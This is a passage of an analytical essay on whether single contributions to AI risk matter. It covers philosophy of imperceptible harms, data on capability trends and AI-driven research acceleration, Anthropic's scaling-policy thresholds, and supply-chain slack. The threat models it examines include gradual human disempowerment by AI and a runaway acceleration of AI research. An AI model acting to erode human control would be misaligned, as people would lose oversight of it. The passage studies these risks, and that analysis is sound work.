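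Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a blackout or any other triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and government at once. AI would take over jobs and then business decisions, and it would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Governments would come to rely on AI administration that works efficiently but gives citizens no real say. They find a similar process in earlier work by Critch and Russell, who describe companies handing control to AI because competition rewards speed. Automated companies would prefer to trade with each other, and an economy could emerge that no longer needs people.

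*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a possible early stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. Economically and culturally important work could then drift away from human values while humans still do part of it.

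*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people's resistance. People interpret what is happening, organise against it, and may react strongly to powerful AI before it exists, much as depositors can bring down a sound bank because they expect it to fail. If so, the response curve might flatten or even dip where new advances provoke a backlash. The objection seems right about the early stages, when workers can still strike and voters can still change the law. It is less reassuring about later stages, because the worry about disempowerment is that these means of resistance stop working.

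### When gradual damage ends in a threshold

Accumulation can lead to a threshold. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. This did no visible damage for a long time, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Once reserves were low enough, the whole system became vulnerable to a shock it would earlier have absorbed. Regulators had not been prompted to step in before then because nothing had failed.

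Disempowerment may have tipping points too. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues make it a research priority to find the levels beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

For a single contributor, though, a hidden threshold of this kind can be equivalent to risk that rises gradually. Suppose the worst shock of the next decade is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 100, and society can survive anything up to 95. The chance of collapse is 5%. If one more round of damage lowers that limit to 94, the chance rises to 6%. Each round raises the risk by the same amount, even though the collapse would be sudden and most rounds would turn out to have made no difference.

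### Steps too small to notice

Gradual harm raises a philosophical problem. If no single step makes things noticeably worse, how can any step be harmful?

The standard example comes from Parfit. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, describes a victim attached to an electric-shock machine with a thousand settings. A thousand torturers each turn the machine up by one setting. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but ends up in excruciating pain. Each torturer can claim that the pain would have been just as bad without their contribution.

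Kagan answers that some turn must have made a difference. If someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?" at each setting, the answer is no at the bottom of the dial and yes at the top, so it must change somewhere in between. Kagan infers that two neighbouring settings feel different, so the case has a threshold. In a 2011 reply, Nefsky pointed out that what people report need not match what they feel. As Hedden explains, the victim's answer might change because of tissue damage that doesn't affect the pain itself. Nefsky also objected that Kagan's argument shows at most that some setting feels different from the one before, not that it is worse.

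Nefsky's more general objection concerns vague boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates the problem with the word "heap". One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make it one, yet with enough grains there is a heap. Nefsky thinks Kagan's overfished lake could be like this. There may be "no precise triggering point" at which the fish can no longer replenish themselves, and so no villager whose extra fish was decisive. "Humanity is in control of AI" looks just as vague. It is hard to believe that a company could end human control by handing one more decision to an AI system.

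*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that only the label is vague. Nobody can say exactly when a fish population stops being "healthy", but the number of offspring it will have is not vague, and that number falls gradually as more fish are caught. People's influence over the economy could likewise shrink with each decision they give up, or with every few, even if no single decision marks the end of "control".

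In another of Nefsky's examples, the moment of change depends on chance. A machine registers charge only in whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Close to one kilovolt, small disturbances could make the reading jump at any moment, so it would be odd to credit the jump to the last tiny increase. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* answers that the last increase need not be the one that mattered. Given the disturbances that actually occurred, there is some minimum voltage without which the reading would not have jumped. Similarly, the shock that brings down a weakened society determines when it collapses, but how much damage people did beforehand determines whether it survives the shock.

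### Hedden's reply

Hedden accepts Kagan's conclusion but rejects his argument for it, and offers one that doesn't depend on what victims say. "Exactly as painful as" is transitive, meaning that if A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. So if every setting on the dial were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. It plainly isn't, so at least one turn changed how much pain there was.

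Two things we can't tell apart may still differ, because many unnoticeable differences can add up to an obvious one. Hedden compares this to two objects that differ in temperature even though a particular thermometer gives the same reading for both. A difference can also matter morally without being noticeable. If an animal felt many degrees of pain but couldn't compare them, it would still be worse for it to suffer more. The argument also covers fairness, goodness and anything else that comes in degrees, so it would apply to a loss of human control.

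Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, takes the other side on what counts as harm. If harm means what the victim experiences, and "experienced as equally harmful" is not transitive, then it's possible that no single act increases the harm. Spiekermann shows that, in that case, it can't all be true that only an act's own consequences can make it wrong, that those consequences must include experienced harm, and that every contribution is wrong. Spiekermann tentatively proposes that an act can be wrong because of what it might cause together with other acts. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, takes a middle position. The leading theories of vagueness all imply that there is a threshold, which supports Kagan, but the threshold may be imperceptible, and crossing it then does no harm if only perceptible differences matter.

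Much of this dispute is about harms that people feel by degrees, unlike human extinction. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky distinguishes acts with an extremely small chance of making a difference from acts that could make only a very tiny one. Contributing to a risk of extinction, like voting, is an act of the first kind. Nobody can perceive a change of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of extinction, but extinction itself would be noticeable. The vagueness objection applies with much more force to gradual disempowerment, where the outcome itself comes in degrees.

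### Outcomes on a par

Hedden concedes that two outcomes may be neither better nor worse than each other and yet not exactly equal. Philosophers call such outcomes "on a par". Someone might find a job in philosophy neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and still think so after the philosophy job's salary goes up by $100. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the philosophy job better.

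With parity, a long series of steps can make things much worse even though no single step does. Hedden changes the torture machine so that each turn makes the pain slightly more intense but also switches it between burning and throbbing. If burning pain is on a par with slightly stronger or weaker throbbing pain, no turn makes things worse, although the last setting is far worse than the first. Hedden thinks climate change may be like this, because a small increase in emissions harms some people, helps others, and affects who will be born. AI could be similar. A slightly better model might speed up the search for new medicines and also make fraud easier, with no exact way to weigh one against the other.

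To handle such cases, Hedden turns to a decision theory called Prospectism. It says to consider every way of putting precise numbers on the outcomes that respects the clear cases of better and worse. An act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one of them. Suppose there are n torturers, and one of them thinks that any number of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to turn the dial. Turning it or leaving it alone then gives the same chance of every outcome in between, so those outcomes cancel. What remains is a 1-in-n chance of the worst outcome if this torturer acts, against a 1-in-n chance of the best one if not. So:

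expected loss from acting = (value of the best outcome − value of the worst outcome) ÷ n

That is again the average effect. The best outcome is better than the worst on every set of numbers, so Prospectism forbids turning the dial, even with parity among the outcomes in between.

A drawback of this result is that prospectism forbids an act even when the agent knows for certain that it won't make the outcome worse. A rival principle from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield permits the act for that reason. Hedden also admits that someone who knows how many others will act may go ahead, and that with partial knowledge the answer depends on the details. AI researchers have partial knowledge. They don't think it equally likely that nobody else will work on AI and that everyone will, so the cancellation doesn't apply to them as it stands. Parity therefore leaves more room for excuses in AI than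 in the torture example, at least for harms that come mixed with benefits.

A precautionary approach faces the same difficulty. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, we should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that developing one slightly more advanced system adds very little to the probability of extinction, and since "likely enough" is vague, one more system never seems to make the risk too high. The principle would probably favour going ahead if applied to each decision separately, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny, but would probably favour caution if applied to all the decisions together. The principle doesn't settle which way to apply it, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change.

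## What AI systems show about jumps and gradual change

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can plot the response curve from experience. Researchers can measure how AI systems perform on tests, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, but two steps separate these scores from risk. The first is from test scores to dangerous capability, which is the harmful things people can do with a model in practice, or the model can do unaided, such as breaking into a power company's network. The second is from dangerous capability to risk to the world, which also depends on who attempts such things, how well others defend themselves and whether society recovers. A smooth rise at one level can produce a jump at the next, so smoothly rising test scores don't by themselves mean that risk rises smoothly.

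### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument over jumps began with test scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues plotted the accuracy of language models against their scale, roughly how much data and computing power went into training them. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved abruptly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They also found many tasks on which performance improves smoothly with scale, some on which it gets worse, and some on which no model beats chance, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out.

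In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring might produce the apparent jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores on all-or-nothing measures, such as exact match, jump while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer rises smoothly and predictably. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole sum right 3% of the time. That rises to 59% when it gets each digit right 90% of the time, and to 95% at 99% per digit. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement on each digit look like the sudden appearance of an ability.

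Smoother scoring removed the jump for some of the abilities on the original list, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies have questioned how general the result is. More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that individual abilities appear abruptly and at random times during training, while a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly. Two models of the same size can have different abilities because their training started from different random numbers. One hypothesis that would explain both the jumps and the smooth decline is that a model learns many small skills, each suddenly, and the jumps add up to what looks like a smooth curve.

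If that is right, a smooth average does little to predict when a particular skill will arise. The same experiments also showed that altering a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, can bring out an ability before the model shows it unaided. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may therefore be close to having it.

Schaeffer's argument also matters less for danger than for measurement. Partial credit is a sensible way to track a model's progress, but a burglar who knows four of the five digits of a door code still can't open the door. When a harmful act requires the whole answer, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant measure, and the jump it shows is real.

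### The trend lines since then

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them to measure how long the tasks take people. It then uses each model's results to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

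METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year and the second by nearly 7. This growth is very fast, but it is a steady exponential that became steeper, with no sign of a jump. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least informative about the strongest models. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, and agents do worse on messier work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but they start from very different levels, so the same smooth progress could make AI dangerous in one field years before another.

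The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and three other measures, and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as older models had. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models.

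Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. The steps between record holders have been small. From OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record beat the last by more than 3.2 points, or about twelve weeks of progress at the average rate. In an earlier analysis that didn't separate the two kinds of model, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. As the different dates illustrate, a modest jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart in a few dozen data points.

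The index's units are arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that capability rises by equal amounts in any practical sense. METR's horizon, for example, rises in a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, and plotted in hours it curves steeply upward. Rescaling can make any stretch of a smooth curve steep or shallow, but the curve stays smooth. The trend data are therefore good evidence against large leaps in general performance, but weak evidence about how much danger each further point on the index brings.

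### Acceleration at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or, METR suggests, its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

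According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

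A release schedule can also make gradual progress look like a jump, because the public does not see the models developed between releases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, with progress at the old rate before and after it. When unreleased models are included, the step becomes a steeper slope. The slope describes the frontier better, because the frontier includes unreleased systems.

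### How smooth progress can produce a sharp outcome

Many harmful projects, like many useful ones, need a long chain of steps to succeed. If each of 20 steps works 90% of the time and one failure ruins everything, the whole chain works 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it works 82% of the time. The longer the chain, the more abruptly its success rate changes as the steps become more reliable.

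| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A 100-step project is almost certain to fail if each step has a 90% chance of success, but likely to succeed if each step has a 99.9% chance. Someone who tested only single steps would record a gain of about ten percentage points.

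The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and cannot be corrected. Real agents often fail for more systematic reasons. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A chain containing one step that the model always fails will itself fail, however reliable the other steps are, and may suddenly start to work when a new model can do that step. Recovering from failures can greatly increase a chain's success rate. If an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the 20-step chain rises from 12% to 82% without any improvement in skill.

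Even a steep rise like this is gradual at the scale of one contributor. Suppose 1,000 equal contributions take the success rate per step from 90% to 99%. On average, each adds 0.07 percentage points to the chance that the 20-step chain succeeds. Removing one from the full 1,000 lowers that chance by about 0.15 points, twice the average, because the curve is steepest at that end. A contribution adds almost nothing only if the chain still almost always fails with all the contributions included, as at 50% per step, or if success is already close to certain.

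Competition can also turn gradual change into a sudden reversal. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, a power company needs 10 days to install the fix, and AI cuts the attackers' time by 10% every month. For the first ten months, the company installs every fix in time. By the eleventh, the attackers need about 9.4 days, and every fix comes too late. Across a whole economy the change is more gradual, because some organisations install fixes within a day and others take months. It would be sudden for everyone only if most organisations depended on the same slow supplier.

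AI also helps defenders find flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, a sign that AI is now finding them in large numbers. Defenders can use a disclosure to repair the flaw, but attackers can use it to learn where to look, so the spike doesn't show which side is gaining.

The sharpest jumps could come from AI speeding up AI research. If AI does a share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast, so the last few percent add far more speed than the first fifty. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which reduces the speedup.

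In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, estimates how far this has already gone. Capability depends on training compute and on methods, so doubling the overall pace through better methods alone requires methods to improve two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods. The pace of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

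Whether this process explodes depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. At double the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth takes 80% as long as the one before, ten years' worth takes 27 months. If each takes 5% longer instead, ten years' worth takes more than six years. A modest difference in this ratio therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

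Such a process doesn't magnify a single contribution when its effect is measured in time. If the pace of research depends only on how capable AI already is, someone who brings today's level forward by a day brings every later level forward by a day too. But the capability gained each day grows, and so does the amount that safety researchers must deal with in that day.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

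Researchers in biology have directly tested whether high test scores translate into dangerous capability. On written benchmarks, frontier models had outperformed experts at troubleshooting and developing laboratory protocols. But a benchmark doesn't show whether a beginner can draw on that expertise to do laboratory work. The few earlier studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

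This is strong evidence that a model with expert-level scores doesn't automatically make beginners dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because completing a whole set of tasks is an all-or-nothing measure. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of success on each of five tasks from 60% to 70%. The share who complete all five would rise from 8% to 17%. With about 75 people in each of two groups, that would mean roughly 6 completions against 13. A trial of this size could miss that doubling, because the difference is too small to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

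The models have also improved. The leading public models of mid-2025 scored between about 147 and 150 on Epoch's index, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 a year later. If success in the laboratory depends on completing every step in a chain, a null result is expected on the flat part of the curve, and it can't show how near the steep part was. If the obstacle is practical skill at the bench, a better model may change little for a long time, and the flat part is a form of slack. Repeating the same trial with successive models could show which explanation is right.

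### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which require certain protections once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. These thresholds don't show that the developers believe risk jumps at those points, because a rule needs a definite cutoff even when risk rises gradually. Speed limits, for example, set an exact number although the danger of driving increases steadily with speed.

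Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good test case because the company has had to decide whether it had crossed one of its own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, sets out what each threshold triggers. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls and stronger security. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it will describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue the relevant goals on a published list of safety projects.

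Either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet the second condition by either observing or expecting the doubling.

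Replacing the whole research staff with AI could mark a real change, because human work would then no longer limit the pace. Doubling the rate of progress is a more arbitrary threshold, since nothing obvious changes at two. Anthropic reworded the policy after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, which differ enormously on Cotra's figures.

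The measurements show how hard it is to set a threshold on a gradual rise. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. If danger jumped at exactly a factor of two, a figure of 1.97 would be alarming, but nobody involved treated it that way.

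On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was based on a forecast, not on that model's capabilities. Anthropic could meet the threshold on 10 November without any new capability appearing that day, so the date reflects the company's expectations and is not evidence of a jump.

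Acting on a forecast makes sense if the danger rises with the speed of progress, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned in its 26 October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. It also withheld the forecasts from the public, so outsiders can't judge how likely the expected doubling is.

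Treating a threshold as the point where danger begins can lead assessors to miss risks that arise before it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic conceded part of the general problem when it revised its policy in February, admitting that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

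Even when capability grows gradually, a threshold set by a developer can create a real step in risk, because the developer's behaviour changes there. If stronger protections start at the threshold, risk drops at that point and then climbs again as capability grows. The most dangerous model could be one just below the threshold, with nearly the same abilities as a model just above it but fewer safeguards. A contribution that pushes a model over the threshold might therefore lower the risk for a while, but only if the developer has the protections ready.

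The episode also bears on the excuse that one contributor's work makes no difference because the threshold is far away or long past. Anthropic wrote its own threshold, held all the internal data and gave outside experts access for months, yet neither Anthropic nor the experts were sure whether it had been past the threshold in July. Locating a jump in the risk of catastrophe is much harder, because nobody has even defined the level at which it would happen, if there is one. An engineer would need to know more than these evaluators did to be sure that this level is nowhere near today's frontier.

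### What an absence of catastrophes can show

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, which is what we would expect for a while under all three shapes. If the chance of catastrophe were a constant 10% each year, four years would pass without one about 66% of the time. If the danger begins at a threshold that frontier models haven't reached, four years would always pass without one. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour the threshold hypothesis over the constant-risk hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. They are also almost no evidence about a hazard that was tiny until recently and is now growing, which is what a graded curve implies while models are still weak.

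Evidence from smaller harms helps more, but using it to predict large harms requires an assumption about how the two are related. A steady rise in AI-assisted break-ins would be consistent with damage that keeps growing in proportion, but equally consistent with Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which society absorbs every incident until a single attack overwhelms it. A laboratory trial can measure what a novice achieves, and an evaluator can measure how fast a company's models improve, but neither can show whether a government would contain an outbreak or whether people would regain control of systems they had come to depend on.

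Contributors who can't rule out any of the shapes have to average over them. Suppose one of the 1,000 contributors in the earlier example thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, risk rises in a straight line, and withdrawing lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. In the second, there is a single threshold that the field almost certainly passed long ago, and withdrawing lowers the risk by 0.000125 points. The expected reduction is about 0.005 points, which is half the average effect, or some 400,000 expected deaths. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which risk is still rising.

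## Slack that absorbs a single contribution

Kagan's shopper has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order only because the shopper can't tell how close the count is to a multiple of 25. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know more. Someone who knows there is slack between the shop and the factory farm can be nearly certain that one purchase will change nothing. The purchase's expected effect is then far below the average effect of all such purchases.

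Budolfson grants that thresholds exist but rejects the inference from "n acts together have effect E, and I don't know how many people will act" to "my act has an expected effect of E/n". The inference fails because a person may have other evidence about how far the present total is from the next threshold, and the chance of crossing it depends much more on that distance than on n.

### The T-shirt business

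In Budolfson's example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost so little that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for many years. A neighbour buys the leftovers to burn in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. The shirts fall apart after a month, so he never carries over stock.

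The 18,001st sale would therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt in expectation, a buyer would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of making that sale. Budolfson says the real chance is dramatically lower. If monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000, and the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. The chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying by 5,000 gives an expected 0.00000006 extra shirts per purchase.

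The result is very different for a business with less steady sales:

| Standard deviation of monthly sales | Distance to the threshold | Extra shirts per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 standard deviations | 0.00000006 |
| 1,000 | 3 standard deviations | 0.02 |
| 1,500 | 2 standard deviations | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.3 |

The gap between normal sales and the threshold is 3,000 shirts in every row, but the rows differ in how far a buyer can rely on it. Budolfson says this reliability matters more than the gap's size. Richard's sales record rules out the last row, because with a standard deviation of 2,000 his sales would stay between 14,000 and 16,000 in only about 38% of months.

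The first row is right only if the normal distribution holds even for very unusual months. Suppose that in one month out of a hundred, a celebrity wears the shirt and sales land anywhere between 15,000 and 25,000. Five steady years would be weak evidence against this, since any five years would have a 55% chance of containing no such month. Including such months raises the expected effect to 0.005 shirts, about 80,000 times the earlier figure. Budolfson's conclusion still holds, because 0.005 is far below one. But half a percent of the average effect isn't always negligible. In the example where 1,000 contributors add 10 percentage points of risk, it would be 4,000 expected deaths.

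Budolfson thinks real supply chains are much like Richard's business. Supermarkets and wholesalers sell expired meat for pet food. Cattle ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford, and when conditions get worse, many cut the feed. A household that turns off its lights changes the local voltage by less than any power producer can measure.

Budolfson is criticising consequentialism, not defending factory farming. On this argument, consequentialism can't explain why buying factory-farmed products would be wrong. Farmers could even make their customers' purchases acceptable by consequentialist standards if they bred and wasted more animals, since the extra slack would absorb any effect a purchase might have had.

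### Whether slack removes thresholds

Hedden replies that slack only moves thresholds further apart. A wholesaler who can sell surplus chickens for dog food may wait for a larger fall in sales before ordering less, but will then cut the order by more. Each shopper is less likely to trigger a cut, but the larger size of the cut makes up for that, as in Kagan's shop.

Budolfson doubts that the difference grows enough. Even if one purchase somehow moved the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would raise almost the same number of animals. Hedden answers that this is true only in the short run. Lower profits leave ranchers with less to spend on next year's herd, discourage newcomers and may lead a few ranchers to switch to sheep.

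*Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman 2018) describes two kinds of slack. Sometimes customers have to use up the slack before production changes, as when an egg producer refills a warehouse only once it is nearly empty. The size of Kagan's threshold is then one warehouse load. In other cases the slack is constant. A firm may let some chickens spoil because tracking every bird would cost more than it saved, and it will waste about the same number whatever one customer does.

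*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) illustrates constant slack with two imaginary grocers. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders a thousand more. ProdigalCo wastes far more meat, but an extra sale changes both shops' orders by the same amount. Waste prevents a customer's choice from affecting orders only if the amount wasted changes to offset that choice.

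Even when slack absorbs a single contribution, the effect may only be postponed. McMullen and Halteman point out that a chicken left unsold today stays in stock and counts towards a later order. Richard's slack never runs out because his shirts fall apart and he starts again each month.

McMullen and Halteman agree that most producers absorb a fall in price and carry on. Those who respond are marginal producers, already close to giving up, and competition ensures there are always some. A typical grower raises 329,000 broiler chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one grower's shipment by a day, a purchase has roughly a 1-in-900 chance of affecting 900 birds. McMullen and Halteman conclude that each purchase leads to nearly one extra chicken in the long run, although they admit they have no accurate studies of the industry's long-run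 response.

### From a million purchases to one

Isaacs and colleagues begin with what economists can observe, citing an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The increase is smaller than a million because the extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less. That reduction is an offset, like the one that rivals can cause in AI, and is not slack. They then give two arguments that what holds for a million purchases roughly holds for one.

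In the parity argument, the expected effects of the million purchases, added one at a time, must total 760,000 chickens, an average of 0.76 each. If one purchase has almost no expected effect, some of the others must have an expected effect above 0.76. So a shopper who claims to have no effect has to explain why their own purchase is so much less effective than those.

Isaacs and colleagues think shoppers usually can't explain why their own purchase would have much less effect than each of a million extra purchases. Spread across the United States over a week, a million purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand chickens' worth of meat in that time. The shopper is right only if the effect of buying a chicken in one shop would greatly change with three more sales there or with extra sales in thousands of distant shops. If the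 purchase is at least half as effective as each of the others, its expected effect is at least half of 0.76.

Under the uncertainty argument, purchases can differ in their effects. Production may respond to consumption in large jumps with long flat stretches between them, but the shopper doesn't know where the year's total will fall relative to those jumps. Suppose that every total between 9 and 10 billion chickens is equally likely. The expected effect of one more purchase is then its average effect across those totals, which equals the rise in production from one end of the range to the other, divided by a billion.

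Nobody's uncertainty is quite so even, so Isaacs and colleagues also prove a more general result. They measure how concentrated a probability distribution is by its tightness. For a distribution with a single peak, this is the probability inside an interval of a chosen length around the peak. In their example, annual consumption is normally distributed around 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million, and the interval is one million chickens long, which gives a tightness of about 0.04.

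Low tightness means that the probabilities hardly change over a stretch of a million chickens. The shopper's purchase is therefore almost equally likely to be any of a million successive steps along the curve. Taken together, these steps have the effect of a million purchases, so a single step has an expected effect of about 0.76. The error from treating the steps as equally likely is at most the tightness times b, where b is the most that a million purchases could add to production, per purchase, from any starting point. Isaacs and colleagues set b at 2. If production never falls when consumption rises, then:

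expected effect of one purchase ≥ 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens

The 0.68 shows that the effect of one purchase can't be thousands of times smaller than the average unless shoppers know the national total very precisely, though the figure itself isn't meant literally.

That leaves Budolfson's claim that the signal from one purchase almost certainly gets lost along the supply chain. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send changes in their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and wholesalers that pass them on to farms by skywriting. Each method works only 10% of the time, so 1% of the signals reach a farm. This would cut the effect of one purchase to a hundredth, but it would cut the effect of a million purchases by the same factor. A million purchases visibly do change production, so the real losses must be far smaller.

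### Where slack wins

Isaacs and colleagues accept Budolfson's verdict on the T-shirts, and their formula shows why. Adding 5,000 sales to a normal month would cross the threshold and add 5,000 shirts, or one shirt per sale. But nearly all the probability lies within an interval of 5,000 around Richard's usual sales, so the tightness is about 1. Since b is also 1, the guaranteed minimum is about 1 − 1 × 1, or zero.

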